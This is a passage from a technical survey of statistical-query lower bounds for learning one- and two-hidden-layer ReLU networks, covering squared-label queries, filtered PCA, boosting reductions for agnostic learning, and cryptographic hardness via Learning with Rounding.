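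The algorithm of Diakonikolas and Kane lowers the exponent to O(m). It estimates all moment tensors up to order 4m and looks for the m directions in which the tensors are largest overall. It then approximates the target by a polynomial on the space V spanned by these directions. The proof must show that no direction with negligible moments up to order 4m becomes important at higher orders.

The reason it cannot is visible with two units. For numbers t_1 and t_2, let s_n = a_1 t_1^n + a_2 t_2^n. Then

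s_2 = (t_1 + t_2)s_1 − t_1 t_2 s_0,

whatever the signs of a_1 and a_2. If s_0 and s_1 are small and t_1 and t_2 lie between −1 and 1, then s_2 is small as well. With m terms, the first m of these sums determine all later ones in the same way. Schur polynomials, a classical family of symmetric polynomials, give the coefficients, and Diakonikolas and Kane show that these do not grow too fast. The algorithm therefore does not need to separate nearly equal units or identify pairs that cancel.

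### How close the bounds are

For a fixed error and m small relative to d, the algorithm of Diakonikolas and Kane matches the exponent in the hidden-plane lower bound up to a constant factor.

That factor is still large. Two hidden-plane networks have a correlation of about d^(−m/4), so the lower bound covers queries as accurate as averages over roughly d^(m/4) examples. The algorithm estimates tensors with up to d^(4m) entries. For m = 20 hidden units, these figures are d^5 and d^80.

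The algorithm of Chen and Narayanan also takes only d^(O(m)) steps on the hidden-plane networks. These networks' weight vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, so each forms its own cluster, and a polynomial of degree proportional to m can isolate it.

### Why the positive-weight method does not carry over

The polynomial-time method of Diakonikolas and colleagues can run on correlational queries alone. The moments are averages of y times a polynomial in x. The refinement step selects examples by their inputs only, so an average of q(x)·y over the selected examples is again a correlational query, with the selection probability as an extra factor in q. The final least-squares fit seems to need y², but

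E[(y − h(x))²] = E[y²] − E[2y·h(x) − h(x)²],

and E[y²] is the same for every hypothesis h. The learner can therefore maximize the last average instead, a replacement that Chen and Narayanan also use to compare candidate networks.

The lower bounds therefore apply to any extension of this method that still relies on correlational queries. Handling mixed signs in polynomial time would contradict the hidden-plane theorem as soon as m grows with d, so a learner that did so would have to use the labels in ways beyond correlational queries. The method fails, for example, on a hidden-plane network with 200 units. The rough search uses moments of order about log(m/ε), but all of this network's moments below order 100 are zero. The estimated matrices then contain only sampling error, and their leading eigenvectors point in arbitrary directions. Extending the search to order 100 would bring the running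 time back to d^(c·m).

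## Why the bounds fail against general queries when labels are exact

Correlational queries fail on the hard networks because positive and negative labels cancel in the averages. Squared labels are never negative, so they don't cancel this way, and a learner allowed to average functions of y² can solve the ReLU versions of both hard families with polynomially many queries. Orthogonality alone therefore does not make real-valued targets hard for general queries.

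### Products of coordinates

The simplest example is y = Π_{i∈S} x_i, the product of k Gaussian coordinates in a hidden set S. Any two such products are orthogonal and each has norm 1, so the earlier count for 10 coordinates out of 1,000 applies. At a tolerance of 0.001, the learner needs at least 2.6 × 10^17 correlational queries.

Now suppose the learner queries the average of y²x_i². Because the coordinates are independent, this average is a product with one factor per coordinate. Each factor is E[x_j²] = 1, except that coordinate i contributes E[x_i⁴] = 3 when it belongs to S. The average is therefore 3 for the ten coordinates in S and 1 for the other 990, so the learner can find S with 1,000 queries, one for each coordinate.

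The counting argument relies on Bessel's inequality, which limits how strongly one fixed function can correlate with many orthogonal targets. The argument fails for general queries because the average of a query q(x, y) under a target f is E[q(x, f(x))], and the function inside that average changes with f.

The query y²x_i² is unbounded, and rare, very large products dominate its average. The learner does better with a bounded query, such as how often |x_i| and |y| both exceed their medians. This works because log|y| is the sum of the k independent terms log|x_i|, so each term has correlation 1/√k with log|y|, or about 0.32 for k = 10. Neither query helps with parities on ±1 strings, because |x_i| and |y| always equal 1.

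Goel and colleagues cite two algorithms of this kind to explain why their orthogonal family cannot by itself rule out general queries. The first, from *Learning Sparse Polynomial Functions* (Andoni, Panigrahy and colleagues, 2013), learns polynomials with few terms. It correlates y² with the Hermite polynomial H_2t(x_1), starting from the largest possible t and working down. The first t with a nonzero correlation is the highest power of x_1 in the target, because at that degree only squares of terms contribute and they all have the same sign. The algorithm extends this to x_2, x_3 and so on until it has found one complete term, then subtracts that term and starts again.

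For Gaussian inputs and polynomials of degree n, the running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε and the number of terms, times 2^(O(n log n)). Independent Gaussian noise in the labels adds only a polynomial factor. By contrast, the best algorithm Andoni and colleagues could cite for noisy parities of n coordinates took about d^(0.8n) steps.

The second algorithm, from *Attribute-efficient learning of monomials over highly-correlated variables* (Andoni, Dudeja and colleagues, 2019), learns single products by taking logarithms. If the target is a product of powers x_i^(β_i), then log|y| = Σ β_i log|x_i|, so finding the exponents is a linear regression problem with few nonzero coefficients. About k² examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are strongly correlated. The guarantee requires exact labels or multiplicative noise, but the method also worked in a simulation with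 512 inputs and additive noise of standard deviation 0.001. With products of eight coordinates and 640 examples, it recovered S exactly in 88 of 100 trials.

### The square of the label on the hard networks

The same idea works for the hard ReLU networks. Since they have no constants inside their units, doubling the input doubles the output. Let V be the r-dimensional space on which the network depends, and let x_V be the projection of x onto V. Then y² = |x_V|²h, where h depends only on the direction of x_V, which is independent of its length. Since |x_V|² has mean r and |x_V|⁴ has mean r(r + 2),

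E[y²(|x_V|² − r)] = (r(r + 2) − r²)E[h] = 2r E[h] = 2E[y²].

The left-hand side is a sum of r terms of the form E[y²((v·x)² − 1)], one for each vector v in an orthonormal basis of V. Symmetry determines each term's share of the total.

For a parity-sign network, V has one dimension for each of the k coordinates in S. Reordering these coordinates does not change the network, so each receives the same share:

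E[y²(x_i² − 1)] = (2/k)E[y²] if i is in S, and 0 otherwise.

For a hidden-plane network, V is the plane. Rotating the plane by π/ℓ changes the sign of the output and leaves y² unchanged. The only symmetric matrices on a plane that such a rotation preserves are multiples of the identity, provided ℓ is at least 2. Hence

E[y²(xxᵀ − I)] = E[y²]·P,

where P is the projection onto the plane.

The four-unit network |z_1| − |z_2|, which belongs to both families, confirms the two formulas. Its squared norm is 2 − 4/π, and

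E[y²z_1²] = 3 + 1 − 2E|z_1|³E|z_2| = 4 − 8/π.

The difference is again 2 − 4/π, which matches both formulas for k = 2 and ℓ = 2. In the parity-sign form, this network is √2 · sign(x_1x_2) · min(|x_1|, |x_2|). The sign factor prevents correlational queries from identifying S, but general queries can identify it from the continuous factor, which is necessary to turn the parity into a ReLU network.

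### Caps, tolerance and noise

To keep the queries bounded, the learner can cap y² at some level B and divide by B. Along any fixed direction in V, the capped square still never decreases as |x_V| grows, so its correlation with |x_V|² − r stays positive. Capping also preserves the symmetries, so the capped matrix is still a positive multiple of P for hidden-plane networks, and the coordinates in S still share the signal equally for parity-sign networks.

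For a parity-sign network with k = 10 and d = 1,000, a cap of one million hardly ever applies, and with this cap 1,000 queries with a tolerance of 10^(−7) find S. Correlational learners need at least 1.2 × 10^9 queries at the same tolerance. The cap is very conservative, but even caps like this require a tolerance of only about m^(−1.44), up to powers of log m.

For hidden-plane networks of norm 1, |y| is at most about 1.2|x_V|, so a cap of 20 is enough. The learner estimates every entry of the matrix and takes the two leading eigenvectors. With a million inputs, 40 hidden units and a tolerance of 10^(−10), this takes 5 × 10^11 queries, and the estimated matrix differs from a multiple of P by at most about 0.002 in any direction. At the same tolerance, correlational learners need more than 6 × 10^22 queries. Once the learner knows the plane, it can find the pattern's angle by testing a grid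 of angles with correlational queries.

Independent label noise does not change either formula. If y = f(x) + ξ and ξ has mean zero, then squaring the label adds 2f(x)ξ + ξ². Both terms average to zero when multiplied by x_i² − 1, the first because ξ has mean zero and the second because ξ² is independent of x_i² − 1, which has mean zero. But noise increases the number of examples needed for an accurate estimate. Diakonikolas and colleagues use this additive noise model in their 2020 paper, so moderate noise does not make their family of networks hard for general queries.

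### Other transformations of the label

Researchers have worked out how much squaring and other label transformations can help when the target depends on a single direction u. The target's information exponent is the lowest positive degree at which it has a nonzero Hermite coefficient. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) cites a lower bound showing that, for a target with information exponent p, correlational learners need either a tolerance of about d^(−p/4) or exponentially many queries. For the target H_10(u·x), p = 10 and this tolerance is about d^(−2.5).

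*Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) points out that the information exponent can fall when the learner replaces y with a function of y. The generative exponent is the lowest value that any such replacement can achieve. According to *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024), it is at most 2 for every polynomial target, including H_10. But for (u·x)² e^(−(u·x)²) it is 4, so no function of the label correlates with a polynomial of degree 1, 2 or 3 in u·x.

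*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that large noise can also make some targets with generative exponent 2 hard again for efficient algorithms, but not others.

### Identifying the target from one example

Vempala and Wilmes give a more general argument in *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*. Suppose any two targets in a finite family have different values at almost every input. Then a single exact example (x, y) identifies the target, because only one member of the family has the value y at x.

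The learner can turn this into statistical queries by numbering the N targets in binary. The j-th query equals +1 if the target that passes through (x, y) has 1 as its j-th digit, and −1 if it has 0. Every example gives the true target's digit, so the average is exactly +1 or −1, and any tolerance below 1 is enough to tell them apart. The learner needs about log₂N queries, which is 78 for the products of 10 coordinates out of 1,000.

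This works even where squaring fails. Andoni and colleagues consider labels y = cos(Σ x_i), where the sum runs over a hidden set S of coordinates and each coordinate is uniform between 0 and 2π. If S has at least two members, the label is independent of each individual coordinate, so no query that combines a function of the label with one coordinate gives any information about S. But the learner can ask, for each i, whether some set containing i would produce exactly the observed label. These d queries identify S at any tolerance below 1/2.

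The condition on the family holds for sigmoid networks because they are analytic, meaning that they equal their power series around every point, and two different analytic functions agree only on a set of probability zero. The sigmoid parity-sign family therefore takes 72 queries when k = 9 and d = 1,000. The condition also holds for hidden-plane ReLU networks whose planes meet only at the origin. On each linear piece, a network's output depends on a nonzero vector in its own plane, so two networks cannot share a piece.

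ReLU parity-sign networks violate the condition. For k = 2, the networks on coordinates {1, 2} and {2, 3} agree whenever x_2 has the smallest absolute value of the three and x_1 and x_3 have the same sign, which happens with probability 1/6. When k is 4 or more, a network outputs 0 whenever the absolute value of one of its coordinates exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its others, and two such networks can both output 0 with positive probability. Using the squared label is therefore the safer way to attack this family.

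### Why this counts as cheating

The query model counts only the number of queries, not the work needed to evaluate them. For a product of 10 coordinates, evaluating one of the 78 queries on an example means finding which ten of the numbers log|x_1|, …, log|x_1,000| add up to log|y|, out of 2.6 × 10^23 possible choices. Vempala and Wilmes themselves object that arbitrary query functions have no concise description. Chen and colleagues call the method a "cheating" algorithm in their 2022 paper on networks with two hidden layers.

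It also depends on labels of unlimited precision. Double-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits, so tens of millions of the 2.6 × 10^23 candidates would typically fit each label. Andoni and colleagues prove that if N targets have identical label distributions and are nearly independent of one another in a strong sense, and labels take only T different values, then a general learner needs at least about Nτ²/(8T) queries. This bound weakens in proportion to T and disappears when labels are exact real numbers.

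Vempala and Wilmes respond by restricting the queries. One restriction limits how quickly a query may change with the label, once all labels are divided by their largest possible size. Their polynomials of degree k stay hard under this restriction. Squaring no longer succeeds, even though y² changes only gradually with y, because these polynomials have rare peaks whose size grows like a power of d with exponent proportional to k. Dividing by such a large number makes typical labels so small that the signal in y² falls below the tolerance.

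### Filtered PCA

The squared label reveals at least one relevant direction for every nonzero ReLU network without constants, because the total signal over V is always 2E[y²]. But it can miss others. Consider the four-unit network

f(z) = |z_1| − (2/π)|z_2|.

For this network, E[y²(z_2² − 1)] is zero, and the whole signal lies along z_1. Correlating y itself with z_2² − 1 would reveal the second direction here, but in larger networks that correlation can also be zero.

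Chen, Klivans and Meka (2020), in *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable*, gave an algorithm that deals with such cases. It is called filtered PCA, after principal component analysis, the standard method of finding the leading eigenvectors of a data matrix. The algorithm estimates

E[ψ(y)(xxᵀ − I)],

where the filter ψ is a function of the label. For every filter, directions perpendicular to V contribute nothing. With ψ(y) = y, this is the matrix A, which is zero on almost all the hard networks. The algorithm instead uses a filter that equals 1 when |y| exceeds a threshold t and 0 otherwise, so it keeps only the inputs with large labels.

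Suppose the output changes by at most Λ times the change in the input. Since f(0) = 0, |y| is at most Λ|x_V|. With t = Λ√(2r), every input that passes the filter has |x_V|² above 2r, while the average over all inputs is r. These inputs are therefore unusually spread out within V, and the leading eigenvector of the matrix lies approximately in V. The proof also shows that large labels are not too rare.

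Finding the remaining directions is harder, because a direction already found may account for all the large labels. Let W be the space found so far. Ideally, the algorithm would filter on |y − f(x_W)|, the part of the label that W does not explain. This is large only if x has a large component in V outside W. Since f is unknown, the algorithm tries every network from a fine grid of ReLU networks on W and accepts a new direction only if the resulting matrix has a large enough eigenvalue. It stops when W explains nearly all the variance, then searches for the best network on W.

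Errors in early directions affect all later rounds. Chen and colleagues prove that a small change in a piecewise linear function changes its filtered matrix at most proportionally. With a weaker bound, the algorithm would have to find the first direction to a precision doubly exponential in r.

Filtered PCA needs a number of examples linear in d and runs in time quadratic in d, up to logarithmic factors. Both also contain a factor exponential in a polynomial of r, m and Λ/ε, where ε is the squared error. When the error is fixed and the number of units grows slowly enough with d, the algorithm learns the hidden-plane networks in polynomial time, which the lower bound rules out for correlational queries. So a learner with limited computation between queries can also exploit the gap between general and correlational queries.

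The method is impractical, however, for networks of even moderate size. When the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices (the largest factors by which they stretch a vector) is at most a constant, the exponent in the running time is of order r³m²/ε² + rm³. For 20 units in a plane (m = 20, r = 2), the second term alone is 16,000.

*The Generative Leap* (2025) extends this to ReLU networks with bias terms. It proves that for every continuous piecewise linear target, transformed labels reveal new directions through polynomials of degree at most 2, even after some directions are known. For a fixed network, the number of examples again grows linearly with d, but the constant factor may be exponential in r.

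### The whole class of one-hidden-layer networks

The queries that solve the hard families do not give an efficient learner for all one-hidden-layer networks. They rely on symmetries that a typical network lacks, and once the learner has found S or the plane, it only has to fit a known pattern. In general, a learner that has found V still has to find all the weight vectors within it, and V may have as many dimensions as there are hidden units.

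For arbitrary output weights, filtered PCA avoids the factor d^(O(m)) in the running time of Diakonikolas and Kane's algorithm, but its own running time grows exponentially in m. In 2022, Chen and colleagues listed the gap between the known algorithms and the lower bounds as an open problem. The 2026 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues settles this problem only for positive output weights.

Whether a lower bound against general queries is possible may depend on the activation. With exact labels, log₂N queries can identify any member of a finite family of N different sigmoid networks, so a family of exponential size cannot yield a superpolynomial bound. This argument, due to Vempala and Wilmes, does not rule out such a bound for ReLU networks, because they can agree on whole regions of inputs. A family would have to remain hard to learn when queries use the square or any other function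 of the label, and the two families of 2020 do not. The known bounds against all statistical queries apply to noisy labels or to networks with two hidden layers.

Zhao defends the restriction to correlational queries as natural for gradients of the squared error, although some gradient-based methods also produce terms in y².

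## Bounds against every statistical query, with noisy labels or a second hidden layer

General queries succeed on the hard networks from 2020 because an exact real-valued label can carry a lot of information about the target. A bound against all queries needs labels that reveal less, such as random labels of +1 and −1 or labels that no function in the class fits well. With exact labels, a second hidden layer allows targets whose output reveals at most one bit.

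### Random labels of +1 and −1

Goel and colleagues turn their parity-sign networks into probabilistic concepts by using the squashed output c(x) as the mean of a random label y = ±1, so y² is 1 for every target. Two independent labels at the same input would help a learner, since their product has mean c(x)², but Gaussian inputs never repeat.

Using the label in other ways doesn't help either. When labels are ±1, any query h(x, y) is the sum of a part that ignores the label and the correlational query ĥ(x)·y, where ĥ(x) = (h(x, 1) − h(x, −1))/2. The first part has the same average for every target, namely the average of h when every label is a fair coin flip. If h has norm at most 1 for each value of the label, then ĥ also has norm at most 1, so the counting argument still applies when the adversary answers with the coin-flip average.

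For the parity-sign networks with 10 relevant coordinates out of 1,000 and exact labels from ReLU units, 1,000 queries of tolerance 10^(−7) find the relevant coordinates by using the squared label. With random labels and the same tolerance, a learner needs at least 2.6 × 10^9 queries of any kind just to distinguish the labels from coin flips.

### From learning to detecting a signal

The last example is an instance of a decision problem in which an algorithm has query access to data labelled either by an unknown target in the family or by coin flips, and must decide which. It has to rule out every target before it can safely answer "coin flips". Each query that gets the reply expected under coin-flip labels rules out at most a fraction 1/s of the targets, where s is the statistical dimension at threshold τ², so the algorithm needs at least s queries.

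Goel and colleagues show that a learner plus one extra query would solve this problem. Suppose the learner is guaranteed to return a hypothesis g whose inner product with the target is at least ε. The algorithm runs the learner and then queries the average of g(x)·y. This average is at least ε if the labels come from a target, and 0 if they are coin flips, whatever g is, so any tolerance below ε/2 separates the two cases.

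Other learners are guaranteed to output a hypothesis within distance ε of the target. If every target has norm at least 3ε, the hypothesis has norm at least 2ε. If the labels are coin flips, the correct answer is the zero function, so the hypothesis has norm at most ε. One more query is again enough to distinguish the two cases, so either way learning takes at least s − 1 queries.

With deterministic ±1 targets, a learner can test a candidate using a single correlation, which gives its distance from the target because both functions have norm 1. Random labels hide the norm of c, so the proof compares the data with coin flips instead of comparing one target with another.

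### The classification theorem

A classifier g with values ±1 mislabels a fresh example with probability 1/2 − ⟨g, c⟩/2. Goel and colleagues proved that, for networks of m ReLU or sigmoid units with a squashed output, reaching an error of 1/2 − ε takes at least d^(c·log m) statistical queries of any kind, unless the tolerance is about d^(−c·log m) or finer. This holds for ε as small as C/m^b, for some constants b and C, so even doing slightly better than guessing is hard.

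The best possible classifier, which predicts the sign of c(x), may not do much better than that. It errs with probability 1/2 − E|c(x)|/2. For the four-unit ReLU network with a tanh output, it is sign(x_1 x_2) and mislabels about 26% of examples. For wide networks, the proof guarantees only that E|c(x)| is at least an inverse polynomial in m.

The reduction works for any family with a large statistical dimension, so it also applies to the hidden-plane family, where it gives a stronger bound. *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* shows that a learner for this family needs either 2^(d^c) general queries or a tolerance of about d^(−c·m). The bound holds for any error whose norm is up to a third of the targets' norm.

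The same paper also considers networks whose hidden units and output take only the values ±1. For odd ℓ, the target is a majority vote of ℓ halfspaces, each of which labels the two sides of a hyperplane +1 and −1. With ℓ = 3, the hidden plane splits into six sectors of 60°, labelled alternately +1 and −1. These functions have norm 1, so even a constant error is hard to reach. Their labels contain no noise, because binary labels are enough for the bound to cover general queries. Randomness is needed only to turn a network's continuous output into binary labels.

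### Arbitrary labels and a single ReLU

A single ReLU is easy to learn from exact labels, since the average of yx is half its weight vector. The agnostic version of the problem, with arbitrary labels, is much harder. The learner has to find a function h with

E[h(x)y] ≥ max E[u(x)y] − ε,

where the maximum runs over all units u(x) = ±ReLU(w·x) with weight vectors of length at most 1. The norm of h may not exceed the largest norm in this class, because otherwise the learner could raise the correlation simply by scaling h up. For ReLUs, a learner that comes close to the smallest squared error also achieves this goal after rescaling.

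Surbhi Goel, Aravind Gollakota and Adam Klivans prove in *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* that repeated calls to such a learner would be enough to learn whole networks. They use a form of boosting, which combines many simple predictors into an accurate one. Each label y is ±1, with average tanh(F*(x)) given x, where F* is a hidden-plane network with output weights ±1/m, and so an average of units ±ReLU(w·x).

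The booster maintains a function F, which starts at 0, and tries to reduce the loss

L(F) = E[log cosh F(x) − y·F(x)].

Up to a constant, this is the logistic loss E[log(1 + e^(−2yF(x)))]. Its derivative with respect to F(x) is tanh F(x) − y. In round t = 0, 1, 2, … the booster

1. replaces each label y by the residual y′ = y − tanh F(x),
2. runs the agnostic learner on the pairs (x, y′) to obtain a function h, and
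3. replaces F by (1 − γ)F + γh, with γ = 2/(t + 2).

After three rounds, F is h_0/6 + h_1/3 + h_2/2. The residuals lie between −2 and 2, and usually no single ReLU fits them well, so the booster needs a learner that works with arbitrary labels. The booster also needs only statistical queries, because F is already computed and any query q(x, y′) about the residuals y′ can be rewritten as the query q(x, y − tanh F(x)) on the original data.

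Every round makes progress because F* is an average of units, so at least one unit correlates with the residual as strongly as F* does. The learner finds a function that correlates nearly as strongly. This procedure is the Frank–Wolfe method from convex optimization. For ReLUs, it brings the loss to within 8/(T + 2) of the loss of F* after T rounds.

A small gap in the loss implies a small squared error. At each input, the expected gap is the area under the curve tanh(u) − tanh F*(x) as u runs from F*(x) to F(x). The slope of tanh is at most 1, so this area is at least half the square of the curve's final height. Hence

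E[(tanh F(x) − tanh F*(x))²] ≤ 2(L(F) − L(F*)).

A squared error of 0.01 thus requires a gap of 0.005. The booster reaches this gap in 1,598 rounds with a learner accurate to 0.00125. The squared loss would not work here, because with it the same procedure learns averages of units but not their squashed versions, and an unsquashed output could not serve as the average of a ±1 label.

Squashed hidden-plane ReLU networks of width m have a norm of at least order 1/m^6 and are hard to learn to an error of that order. An agnostic learner with accuracy of order ε can be used to learn them to an error of order √ε. Setting m to about ε^(−1/12) makes the two errors match, so the agnostic learner must make at least ε·2^(d^c) queries or use a tolerance of about d^(−c·ε^(−1/12)) or finer. The factor ε accounts for the number of rounds.

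This exponent grows slowly as ε shrinks, doubling only when ε falls by a factor of 4,096. For any fixed ε, the required tolerance is only an inverse polynomial in d, so the bound becomes superpolynomial only when ε shrinks as d grows. The quantity ε·2^(d^c) falls as the task gets harder because the tolerance also becomes finer, and fewer queries are needed when each answer is more accurate.

A learner can estimate the Hermite coefficients of the average label up to a degree of order ε^(−4/3), which takes d^(O(ε^(−4/3))) queries. This is far from the lower bound, whose exponent grows with 1/ε to the power 1/12 rather than 4/3. For a single sigmoid, the upper and lower bounds nearly match, since both have an exponent of order log²(1/ε), up to smaller factors in the upper bound.

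The reduction works for every non-polynomial activation. It also applies to products of k coordinates, which are easy to learn from exact labels. Andoni and colleagues had left open whether their logarithmic method could be made to tolerate noise. With arbitrary labels, any statistical query learner needs about d^(c·k)·τ^(5/2) queries, for ε at most e^(−c·k) and τ at most ε².

### Explicit hard labels along one direction

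The boosting proof shows that some round must give the agnostic learner hard labels, but it does not identify which one. Concurrently and independently, Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis (2020) constructed hard labels directly in *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs*.

They use functions f of one variable with values ±1, at most k sign changes and zero correlation with every polynomial of degree below k. An example for k = 3 is f(z) = 1 when z < −1.18 or 0 < z < 1.18, and f(z) = −1 otherwise. This function is odd, so it has zero correlation with 1 and z², and the breakpoint √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18 is chosen so that its correlation with z is also zero. The labels are f(v·x) for an unknown direction v. Targets with directions u and v have a correlation of at most about |u·v|^k, so the usual counting argument applies. Because the labels are binary, it applies to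 general queries too.

A single halfspace can still predict these labels better than chance. For k = 3, the sign of v·x agrees with the label on 76% of inputs. In general, f is constant on at most k + 1 intervals, so one of them has probability at least 1/(k + 1), and some halfspace has correlation at least 1/(2k) with the label. An agnostic learner with ε well below 1/k would therefore have to predict better than chance, which the count rules out.

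To show that f exists for every k, the proof starts from a function that alternates rapidly between +1 and −1, whose low moments are all close to zero. It then slides the breakpoints while keeping these moments constant. Each slide ends when two breakpoints merge or one moves off to infinity, which leaves fewer breakpoints. This repeats until only k remain, and a limiting argument makes the moments exactly zero.

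Agnostic learning of halfspaces therefore takes at least d^(c/ε) queries at tolerance d^(−c/ε), for some constant c. The best known algorithm runs in time d^(O(1/ε²)). A similar function that also correlates with a ReLU gives a bound of d^(c/ε^(c′)) for ReLU regression, where c′ is another constant and c may differ from the one above.

At a comparable tolerance, the boosting proof shows that a learner needs a number of queries exponential in d, while the direct construction gives a lower bound that is only a power of d when ε is fixed. The direct construction shows the source of the difficulty more clearly, because its labels are a simple deterministic function of one direction and are hard to learn only because a halfspace or a ReLU fits them poorly. The bound does not rule out weaker guarantees, and polynomial-time algorithms achieve an error of at most a constant times that of the best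 halfspace or ReLU, plus ε.

### From bit strings to Gaussian inputs

When labels are exact, a continuous network has to produce the binary outputs that make parities hard. In 2021, Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi found a way to convert hard problems on bit strings into problems on Gaussian inputs without adding noise.

Let x be a uniformly random string of n bits with label y = f(x). For example, y could be 1 if an unknown subset S of the bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. For each bit, the learner draws the absolute value of a standard normal variable and negates it if the bit is 0. The resulting vector z is exactly Gaussian. The label y is a function of the signs of z, but a ReLU network cannot compute it exactly, because y jumps where a coordinate crosses 0 and the network's output is continuous.

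Daniely and Vardi therefore use two continuous functions of one variable. The rounding function N_1(t) is 0 below −δ, 1 above δ and linear in between. The warning function N_2(t) is 1 when |t| ≤ δ, where the rounding is unreliable, and falls linearly to 0 at |t| = 2δ. The new target is

f′(z) = ReLU(f(N_1(z)) − N_2(z_1) − … − N_2(z_n)).

If any coordinate lies within δ of zero, the warnings add up to at least 1 and the output is 0. Otherwise the rounding is exact and f(N_1(z)) equals y. In both cases

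f′(z) = ReLU(y − N_2(z_1) − … − N_2(z_n)),

so the learner can compute the new label from y and z without knowing f. With δ = 0.01, suppose one coordinate is 0.015 and all others are far from 0. Then the label is 0.5 if y = 1 and 0 if y = 0.

The real-valued label thus gives the learner no information about f beyond the single bit y. The argument that identifies a target from one exact example does not apply here, because it requires any two targets to differ at almost every input. Two different parities agree on half of all bit strings, and their converted versions agree whenever the signs of z form one of these strings, so they agree with probability at least 1/2.

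The conversion doesn't make learning easier with general queries either. A learner for bit strings can answer a query about z and its label by averaging the query over the random absolute values, which requires no data, and submitting the result as a query about x and y. A learner for the converted networks would therefore also learn parities, which takes on the order of 2^n·τ² queries of any kind.

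### Saving a hidden layer

For parities, this construction has three hidden layers: one for rounding, one for the parity and one for the outer ReLU. Chen and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on two-hidden-layer networks, remove one of them. They use the fact that a parity depends only on the number of ones in S, a whole number between 0 and n. The new target checks each odd value j separately:

f″(z) = Σ_j G(N_2(z_1), …, N_2(z_n); h(N_1(z)) − j),

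where h adds up the coordinates in S. The first hidden layer computes the rounding and the warnings, and the second computes the gate G. The gate has to be 0 when its last argument is a nonzero integer, so that only the correct count contributes. It also has to be 0 when any warning equals 1, so that unreliable rounding never affects the output.

The second condition is the difficult one to meet with a single layer. For two warnings s_1 and s_2 and any function ψ, the combination

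ψ(s_1, s_2) − ψ(1, s_2) − ψ(s_1, 1) + ψ(1, 1)

is 0 whenever s_1 or s_2 is 1, because the terms cancel in pairs. For n warnings, a formula of this type has 2^n terms. Chen and colleagues make it much shorter by allowing it to fail on very rare inputs. They choose the unreliable zones so narrow that a coordinate falls into one with probability n^(−10r), where r grows slowly with n. More than r warnings then equal 1 at the same time with probability at most n^(−9r²), and a formula with about n^(O(r)) terms handles all other cases. Adding unused inputs until there are d = n^r of them makes the size of the network, and its weights, polynomial in d.

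In the shorter formula, the gate is 0 whenever all warnings are 0, so the target is 0 on almost all inputs. The output depends on y only when a coordinate lies in the narrow strip between reliable and unreliable rounding. For example, if exactly one warning is nonzero and has a value s of at most 1/n, the output is s·y. The probability that some coordinate lies in this strip is an inverse polynomial in d, so any two of these targets agree on almost all inputs, and the constant 0 already has a very small squared error. The theorem therefore shows hardness only for learning to a squared error below some inverse polynomial in d, whereas the three-layer construction is hard at a constant squared error of 1/64.

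With r = log₂ n, the theorem states that a learner needs on the order of

2^(2^√(log₂ d))·τ²

statistical queries of any kind, for tolerances τ down to about d^(−√(log₂ d)). This grows faster than any quasipolynomial but more slowly than an exponential in a power of d. The bound does not contradict filtered PCA, which is efficient only for small networks without constants in their units. The hard networks have such constants, and their size grows polynomially with d. Nor does the proof depend on cancellations peculiar to the Gaussian. It works for any symmetric distribution with independent coordinates that are not too concentrated.

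### Learning with Rounding

Like ordinary parities, the converted parities can be learned from individual examples. The learner keeps only the informative examples, reads off the bits and their labels, and finds S by Gaussian elimination. Chen and colleagues therefore give a second proof based on Learning with Rounding, a problem from cryptography.

In this problem, x is a string of n digits between 0 and q − 1, and w is a secret string of the same kind. The label of x is the remainder of w·x after division by q, rounded to one of p coarser levels. With q = 16, p = 4, w = (3, 5) and x = (7, 4), w·x is 41, the remainder is 9, and the label is 2/4. Remainders of 7 and 8 give the same label. Without rounding, each example would give a linear equation for w, but rounding discards the low-order information needed to solve these equations by elimination.

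The conversion also works here with minor changes. The rounding function becomes a staircase with q steps of equal probability under the Gaussian, and w·x takes only polynomially many values when q is polynomial in n. Learning these functions requires on the order of q^(n−1)·τ² statistical queries, with no unproven assumption. Like the converted parities, the new family is therefore hard for general queries, but no shortcut like Gaussian elimination is known for it.

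This extends the result beyond statistical queries. If any algorithm could learn two-hidden-layer ReLU networks from Gaussian examples in polynomial time, to inverse polynomial squared error, then some algorithm would solve Learning with Rounding in time n^(O(r)), where r may grow as slowly as one likes. Chen and colleagues call the hardness of Learning with Rounding a conjecture. Cryptographers have proved that a closely related problem, Learning with Errors, which adds random errors instead of rounding, is as hard as certain worst-case lattice problems. With a polynomial q, the known reductions carry this hardness over to Learning with Rounding only when the number of examples is limited relative to q. A learner allowed any polynomial number of examples may exceed this limit.

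The older conversion also covers learners that choose their own inputs. To compute the label at a requested input z, one queries f at the signs of z and subtracts the warnings. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, networks with some fixed number of hidden layers are hard to learn to a small constant error even for these learners. Under one such assumption, decisional Diffie–Hellman, six hidden layers are enough for hardness. One-hidden-layer ReLU networks can be learned efficiently in this setting.

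### The bounds side by side

In the table, each c is a positive constant that may differ between entries. For arbitrary labels, the depth is that of the functions the learner has to compete with.

| Labels | Depth | Source of hardness | Queries covered | Minimum number of queries | Unless some tolerance is as fine as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, real-valued | One hidden layer | Parity signs | Correlational | d^(c·log m) | d^(−c·log m) |
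| Exact, real-valued | One hidden layer | Hidden planes | Correlational | 2^(d^c) | d^(−c·m) + 2^(−d^c) |
| Random ±1 | One hidden layer, squashed output | Parity signs | All | d^(c·log m) | d^(−c·log m) |
| Random ±1 | One hidden layer, squashed output | Hidden planes | All | 2^(d^c) | d^(−c·m) + 2^(−d^c) |
| Arbitrary | Single ReLU | Boosting to hidden planes | All | ε·2^(d^c) | d^(−c·ε^(−1/12)) |
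| Arbitrary | Single ReLU | Hidden direction | All | d^(c/ε^c) | d^(−c/ε^c) |
| Arbitrary | Single halfspace | Hidden direction | All | d^(c/ε) | d^(−c/ε) |
| Exact, real-valued | Two hidden layers | Converted parities | All | 2^(2^√(log₂ d))·τ², up to a constant | d^(−√(log₂ d)) |

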